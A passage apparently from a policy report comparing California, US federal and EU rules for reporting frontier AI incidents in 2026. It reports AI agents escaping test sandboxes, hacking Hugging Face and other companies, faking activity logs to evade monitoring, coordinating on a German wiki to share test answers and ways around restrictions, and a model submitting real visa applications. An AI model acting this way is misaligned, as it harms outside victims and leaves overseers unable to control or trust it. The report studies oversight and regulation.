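They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since the models had got around its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means to complete the task, and nobody outside the company knew at the time whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since reported that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception because it looks very much like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

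The incident also took place during an evaluation, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing hacking skills inside a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, had not planned for an attack on a real company. They concluded that the incident arguably met this part of the definition. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

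The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. This break-in caused little financial damage and no injuries, which is far short of an event that kills 50 people.

There is a reasonable argument that the incident did show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. If hundreds of agents can do this to a technology company by accident, they could plausibly do it to a hospital or a power grid. But the act doesn't specify how much extra risk is "material" or what to compare it with, and the developer makes the first judgement.

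Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that regulators need incident reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but these laws require a report only once someone already knows. Drug companies, by contrast, must report most side effects whether or not they think the drug caused them.

### California's decision, and the incidents that followed

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

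The decision is defensible, because a careful lawyer could easily conclude that the last part of the definition wasn't met. The timing is harder to defend, because Snow gave this answer 16 days before METR published its evidence about the faked logs. The spokesperson also avoided the main concern, that the AI systems had carried out the attack themselves.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the companies' models had met the act's thresholds when it passed. Before the bill passed, an analysis for a California Assembly committee had described it as "very light-touch", so its limits were deliberate.

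More incidents came to light over the following months, and companies decided for themselves whom to tell and when. Fischer and Presta describe two of the worst cases:

- An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.
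- Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. A 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped with any of them, since it applies only to events that a company must report. According to GovAI, the public found out about the breakouts from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and their victims.

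Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for SB 53 to be stronger. No one can know whether audits would have prevented the break-in, but they might have told the state more about the company's safeguards than METR could.

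### California acts without a report

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the incident. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which Cal OES has no power to demand under SB 53. But lawsuits are slow, and they give other companies a reason to write less down. Criminal law may be even less suited to these cases. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone *intentionally* gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted without instructions.

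On 18 September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws and to look at how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. He told agencies to speed up work under two newly signed laws. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

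The resulting plan came out on 18 November, two days after the lawsuit. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would:

- set baseline safety standards itself, instead of leaving them to each company;
- require independent testing of models throughout training, development and use;
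- require companies to report more kinds of incident;
- require verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- have the power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

These proposals go well beyond reporting. A shutdown power would give California something like the FAA's ability to ground an aircraft. But the proposals are only recommendations, and SB 53's definition still applies.

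The Hugging Face incident led to an investigation, a lawsuit, an executive order and a reform plan, although it never counted as reportable. This doesn't show that mandatory reports are unnecessary, because Hugging Face was a technology company that noticed the intrusion within days and was willing to publicise it. A victim with less expertise might not have noticed, and California would have depended on OpenAI to volunteer the information.

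### Federal law before October 2026

No federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some older laws can apply, depending on the consequences of an incident. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.

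These laws are of little use if a model does something alarming in testing but no investor or customer suffers. A report could do the most to prevent harm at that stage, because the company may not have released the model yet.

In late September, the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, committing to four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. A few days later, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI.

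### Anthropic's disclosures and the White House's demand

The task force's first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on the department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

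Anthropic had itself reported this unintended action to the government, along with several others, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model had confused a test with the real world, and nobody had noticed for months. Nobody had hacked the model, and it had not broken into anything.

According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the visa applications prompted the task force's first action. The task force told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility".

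No law backed the task force's demand. The task force set no reporting threshold, and "immediately" could mean after the event or after its discovery, which may have been months apart for the visa applications. Anthropic was also an awkward first target because it had come forward voluntarily. A company that hadn't looked for such incidents would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided the criticism.

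The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, took on building a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) and other problems.

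### Control incidents and near misses

The day after that meeting, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST, the federal agency that sets technical standards, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. Their definition of an incident covers far more than California's.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implied, but they must define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

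"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident. This separates control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The same event can be both, as at Hugging Face. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery.

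A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent found a way out of its sandbox and a monitor shut it down before it escaped, California would require a report only when the agent had used deception and shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the federal definition, the company would need to show only that an escape had been reasonably foreseeable.

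The two definitions give very different answers for most of the events of 2026, and neither covers everything that a government might want to know:

| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Almost certainly |
| An Anthropic model submits real visa applications | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt and it didn't apparently deceive Anthropic | Probably |
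| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Almost certainly not, for the same reasons | Probably |
| An attacker hijacks an agent, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | Not primarily, because the attacker gave the instructions |
| A human thief steals a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | No, because no agent acted |

Michael's reporting system is supposed to cover breaches and jailbreaks, so it could include the last two. The word "significant" still leaves companies some room to decide that an action was too minor to count, much as "serious" does for aircraft repair stations. The agencies deferred a common set of severity scores and told companies to set their own in the meantime.

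Reporting is the last of five stages in the guidance, after preparation, detection, response and recovery. Under the guidance, companies should tell the government and the public about an incident and work with the people affected. The agencies also want companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel might have helped the Philadelphia police. Hoefer adds that companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting an agent. A company that did all this would produce a much more useful record than California's four-item report.

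But companies don't have to follow the federal guidance. It could become binding in one way, through California's SB 53. Under that law, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document then violates state law if it falls short. Cal OES would have to decide whether voluntary practices are strict enough to qualify. A developer would also have to volunteer for a much wider duty than it has now, which seems unlikely unless it gets something in return.

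In mid-November, the task force urged federal agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article from Emergent, a software company with a news blog. Officials reportedly worried that the existing approach to enforcement was discouraging companies from sharing information. The details may be wrong, because the article relies on an unnamed official and is inconsistent about the date of the meeting.

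If the account is right, the task force moved from threats to leniency in about a month. Pilots who report to NASA receive similar leniency, but under published conditions. The task force's recommendation would let each agency set its own limits, and it couldn't stop a state attorney general from suing. Michael was still working with AI companies on a standard way to report incidents.

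## Frontier AI incident reporting in the European Union

In the European Union, AI companies report incidents to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office enforces the rules for the largest models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It can demand documents and test a model, and companies that refuse face fines. California's Cal OES can do none of this. OpenAI notified the European AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, which California had decided fell below its own threshold. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to, because the act may not apply to a model that its developer is still testing.

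### Which models and incidents count

The reporting duty, in Article 55(1)(c) of the act, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many different tasks. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies outside the EU must also comply and appoint a representative in the EU, according to The Next Web.

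These companies must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, in the words of *Article 55*. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following, as summarised in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024):

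- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlike California's definition, this list sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and an indirect contribution to the harm is enough. But harm must still have occurred, so an agent that escapes without doing damage may not qualify. The act also doesn't specify how severe harm to property must be. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, which are covered by a separate reporting duty under Article 73. The draft expressly excludes Article 55.

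### Deadlines and contents

"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed all of it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for a first report:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
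| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because an attack or a power cut can spread while the company investigates. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The act's own list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches, so the Code's second row is very important for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

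The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It follows the Code, which requires far more than California's short statement. The first report must give:

- the dates of the incident;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved and the evidence of its role;
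- what the company has done or will do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The company must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss therefore appears in a report only as background to a serious incident.

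As act legal notes, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the reports, so outsiders know only what the Commission or the company chooses to tell them. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation of incidents. Unless the AI Office investigates further, the analysis of what went wrong comes from the company whose model was responsible.

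### What the Commission can do

Companies have had to report since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Before then it could only ask for cooperation. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission now has four main powers, which become more intrusive as they go on:

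1. It can request documents and information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
2. It can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
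3. It can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

None of these powers comes with a predefined response to an incident report. When the AI Office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts issues a formal alert about a model, the office has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe. No such deadline applies when a company reports that its own model has hurt someone. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice.

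The power to request fixes is also oddly drafted. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask companies to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties for the riskiest models. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern. Read literally, the article sets no such condition for requesting a withdrawal or recall, although a recall would be much harder to justify as "necessary and appropriate".

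Sources disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict models and that fines were its strongest power. The act supports Regnier, but Scannell has a point, because the Commission makes a request and enforces it with a fine. The FAA's order on the A320, by contrast, made it illegal to fly the aircraft.

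The AI Office can get information from complaints and whistleblowers as well as from companies' reports. It has set up separate online channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Three OpenAI incidents

None of OpenAI's reports is public. What is known about them comes mostly from Commission officials answering journalists' questions, and it leaves large gaps.

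| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office | Date of the report | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Not disclosed | The AI Act, but the clause is not disclosed |
| German wiki | Disputed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| RubyGems | None as of 18 September 2026 | None | None |

**Hugging Face.** *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a reposted news article, reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. In Anthropic's incident, a model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* confirmed the same day that the Commission was talking to both companies. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* later described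 OpenAI as having reported the incident to the AI Office.

If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission something before its public announcement on 21 July, but that could have been a telephone call, with the formal report coming later. It's therefore impossible to tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline, which also depends on when it realised that its agents were responsible. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination, which an unrelated outage revealed about two months later.

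In the spring, OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German site for programmers that anyone could edit. Over two months they left about 18,000 messages there, sharing answers to test questions and ways to get around their restrictions. Reuters reported that two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published their findings. According to Satter, the company's officials had known about it for weeks.

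News outlets differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September Regnier told journalists, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to an AFP story published in The Star as *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He would not say when it had arrived. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) all took him to mean a report about the wiki, but on 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident.

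These accounts are hard to reconcile. Regnier's quoted words don't name the incident, so he could have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. OpenAI had said that the two incidents were unrelated and that a report on one wouldn't have included the other. A report on the wiki seems somewhat more likely than not, because several outlets read his answer that way and Reuters put it in its headline. But they all relied on one spokesman, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

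Even if OpenAI filed a report, it's unclear which rule it was following. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without doing damage. OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), not as a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If the 15-day deadline for harm to property applied, a report filed in August might have been on time, but one filed after the researchers published would probably have been late.

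On 11 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They believed that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

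Euractiv's headline says that OpenAI failed to report the incident as EU rules require, which goes further than the spokesperson did. If OpenAI's version is correct, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right that the agents attempted an attack, an attempt that did no serious harm may not count as a serious incident. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported is also the worst one known. A company could naturally read a vague threshold this way, and the Commission hasn't published an interpretation that rules it out.

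OpenAI announced on 16 September its own framework for reporting misalignment faster, and disclosed further cases. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that expanding the law would be a more durable solution.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in centers on Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 3(63) similarly excludes such models from the definition of a general-purpose model. These exclusions are meant to let companies experiment without having to satisfy rules written for finished products.

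Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. He considers this gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. He argues that aviation handled the same problem better because its independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

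Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude instead that this incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The four main arguments for a duty to report each have a weakness.

The simplest argument is that one of the models was a commercial product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe and that OpenAI must report serious incidents involving it. However, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released. According to DW, GPT-5.6 launched only in July, so what Sol did and on which days may matter. This argument would not apply to a future incident in which every model was unreleased.

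Another argument relies on the fact that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents were in the real world once they reached Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves a controlled environment. But the act defines real-world testing as a trial that a company runs to gather data, and OpenAI didn't intend to test anything on Hugging Face.

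The Commission has argued more broadly that using a model internally might itself count as placing it on the market. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes an exception for internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights, and does not involve a model with systemic risk. The most advanced models fail the last condition, so their developers can't rely on this exception. It's less clear that a model in testing has been put to use, and a model that is exempt as research may not legally be a general-purpose model.

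The European Commission's *Recital 115* describes the reporting duty as arising when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. If development counts, excluding testing seems strange. But a recital explains the purpose of a law and can't override one of its articles.

The internal-use argument looks the most promising, because it would cover unreleased models and doesn't depend on how an agent escaped. But it would require a very broad definition of a market. OpenAI's notification to the AI Office doesn't settle the issue, since a cautious company might report an incident it believed was exempt.

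The Commission told MLex that it would assess incidents case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He said the act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that break out of their tests. As a quicker remedy, Küsters suggests that the Commission explain in the Code or in guidance how companies should report incidents from pre-release testing.

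### What prompted the requests for information

MLex reported that by 7 September, about five weeks after the Commission gained its powers, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in an interview that it had sent requests to developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that these requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

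On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that one topic of the requests was security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she named two more topics, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

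The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations. It sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In Dublin, Virkkunen did not name either company.

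These may not be the requests Virkkunen had confirmed earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to the Commission since July, so the Commission could have left them out at first. In that case, the AI Office would have started with informal talks and moved to formal requests when the talks produced too little, as it had said it would.

Incident reports probably don't explain the broad set of requests. A report from one company would be a strange reason to ask 30 others about their security, and no incident report would lead the Commission to ask about copyright. A better explanation is that the Commission's powers began on 2 August and the break-ins had alarmed the public.

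The reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to being a case of disclosure triggering regulatory action, because they concerned specific incidents that both companies had told the Commission about. But both incidents were public before the Commission had any power to demand information, so it would have had reason to ask even if neither company had contacted it. In the RubyGems case, the AI Office approached OpenAI, or at least stayed in contact with it, without a formal report. The companies' private disclosures may have influenced the questions more than the decision to ask them. The law requires each request to state its purpose, so the letters could show what prompted the requests, but the Commission hasn't published them.

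The requests are the furthest step the AI Office is publicly known to have taken over these incidents. It has announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. She argues that access alone would not be enough, because companies would still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose those decisions.

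If the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate their models itself. For an unreleased model, it would first have to take a position on whether the act applies.

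## Which of these features frontier AI reporting has

The EU's rules have the most of the eight features that helped reports lead to action in other industries, and the US federal guidance has the fewest. None of the three sets of rules fully has the first three features in this table, which are the ones that look necessary.

| Feature | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | US federal guidance | EU AI Act and its Code |
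|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with a duty to follow up | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Power over every product of a type | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A way to check the firm's account | Partial | Partial | Present |
| A clear reporting threshold | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A fast first report, then a fuller one | Partial | Partial | Present |
| A scale linking seriousness to response | Absent | Partial | Absent |
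| Penalties, with protection for candour | Partial | Absent | Present |
| Data on exposure | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Cal OES must review every report a developer sends, but it has no duty to act on them. The AI Office has a deadline for responding to its scientific panel's alerts but not to companies' reports. The three US agencies have created channels for sharing incidents and near misses, according to Hoefer. But their guidance is for companies, so it doesn't oblige anyone in government to act on a report.

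When a model runs only on its developer's servers, an order about that model covers every copy, much as an airworthiness directive covers every aircraft of a type. Other companies' models that share the weakness are harder to deal with. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. The Commission would probably have to approach each company separately and rely on fines to enforce its requests, and Cal OES can't restrict a model.

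The Commission can check a company's account itself, but it isn't publicly known to have done more than request documents. The states depend on whistleblowers, tips from the public and lawsuits. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies work with independent auditors and take reports from outsiders. That would add a second source of information, but the company would control it.

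All three thresholds are unclear in places. The state laws are clear enough once somebody is hurt, but unclear before then. The federal definition covers near misses, but a company has to judge which uninstructed actions are "significant". It's uncertain whether the EU duty covers models in testing. The Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding.

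Only the EU's Code sets deadlines for both a first report and a full analysis. The federal guidance recommends after-action reports, and the states require nothing after the first short statement.

No government has attached a predefined response to any class of AI incident. The federal guidance is rated "partial" because it advises each company to write its own policy setting out the intended response to defined scenarios, and to use software that enforces the policy automatically. Each company must also create its own severity scores, so an incident rated serious at one company may be rated minor at another.

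The EU has large fines and assures companies that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The states have smaller fines and keep reports out of public records, but a plaintiff could still seek the company's own documents in court. None of these reports has to include how many agents the company was running or for how long.

### The Hugging Face break-in under nuclear rules

If OpenAI had been subject to rules like the NRC's event reporting rules in 2026, the reporting period would have started with something staff could observe, such as an internet connection from a test environment that was supposed to have none. Nobody would have had to decide whether the model had been deceptive or had increased catastrophic risk.

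OpenAI would have had perhaps four hours to phone the regulator. If the irregular activity it noticed in May included such a connection, that call would have come about two months before Hugging Face's announcement. A second call could be due within an hour of agents getting into somebody else's systems, so that the regulator could warn the victim. But OpenAI's monitoring missed much of what its agents were doing, whereas a reactor trip is obvious to everyone in the control room. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion but couldn't have told a regulator whose agents were responsible.

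A duty officer would take the call and pass it to inspectors and risk analysts. California's equivalent would be the state's cybersecurity centre, through which companies file their reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre has no inspectors at OpenAI who could have read the logs that day. METR's researchers read them later, on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

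The analysts would then try to estimate how close the event came to a disaster. A rough equivalent of the NRC's core damage calculation might be:

chance of catastrophe = chance they attack a dangerous target × chance its defences fail × chance the damage is catastrophic

Multiplying invented values of 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in a million, which is about the level at which NRC managers can consider their smallest special inspection. If each value were ten times higher, the result would be 1 in 1,000, which the NRC would call a significant precursor. It found none of those at reactors for two decades. The exercise fails at this point because nobody has the evidence to choose between the two sets of values.

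More data might not solve the problem soon. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times, but an AI agent, unlike a broken pump, might search for other weak points in the system. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities.

It isn't clear what to count. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack were sharing messages, so their choices weren't independent. If they had been, and each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a more dangerous target, the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 50 percent.

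The regulator could still do a lot without a risk estimate. Some of the NRC's inspection criteria don't need one, and an AI rule could similarly require managers to consider an inspection whenever an agent compromises an outside system. OpenAI might have to keep the tests switched off until the regulator accepted that the containment was fixed. OpenAI's written report, due within 60 days, would answer many of the questions Arnold and Llerena asked in July. They wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and how it planned to restart testing safely.

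The regulator would also send every other developer a bulletin asking it to search its logs for similar connections. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after the break-in, other developers quickly found similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A bulletin in May 2026 might have prompted that search before the attack on Hugging Face.

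The missing risk estimate would matter most for expensive decisions. A regulator can send inspectors because a company broke a rule, but it would struggle to justify stopping the company's training for six months without knowing whether the danger was one in a million or one in a thousand.

### How far the comparison with other industries holds

Only a few companies train frontier models, but the number of reports a regulator receives would still depend on the reporting threshold. The Governor of California refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In September, developers were investigating "tens of thousands" of security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). Most of those were probably minor, but a rule that covered every security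 incident could overwhelm an AI regulator the way drivers' complaints overwhelmed NHTSA.

Having few developers also makes anonymity difficult. If California's annual report describes an anonymized incident with an unusual model, many readers will guess the developer. But the regulator could get to know each company well, and it wouldn't need the FDA's statistical methods to find a pattern among a few dozen detailed reports.

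AI models also change faster than nuclear equipment. A report about a nuclear valve stays useful because plants run similar valves for decades, while a developer may retire a model before finishing its investigation of an incident. Lessons about the test environment should last longer. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. This is probably right about much of what went wrong, but OpenAI's agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw, so stricter compliance might not have contained them.

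The regulator's dependence on the company for information is a more serious problem. Justin Philip Flores raised it in a comment on *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina's article on CircleID. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course whether or not the pilot reports it, but nobody outside an AI company can observe its agents this way.

The company may not have a clear view either. Flores describes how a cloud provider's firewall caught an escape by ROME, an Alibaba agent. The team training ROME first took the escape for an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with their training records.

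Developers see even less of what happens with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the companies that deploy models as well as those that train them.

Harm can also occur before release, as it did at Hugging Face. Rules for cars and medicines mostly concern products in use, so they are a poor template for addressing such harm. Nuclear power rules are a closer match, because a reactor is dangerous to its neighbours whether or not anyone buys its electricity. A rule that applied to AI companies' computing sites rather than their products would avoid the EU's dispute over when a model is on the market.

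AI incidents are in some ways easier to deal with, because agents leave detailed logs that help investigators reconstruct an attack. But these logs are less reliable than a flight recorder because agents can fake them, as OpenAI's did. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The tamper-resistant logs in the federal guidance would help if agents can't reach the system that stores them.

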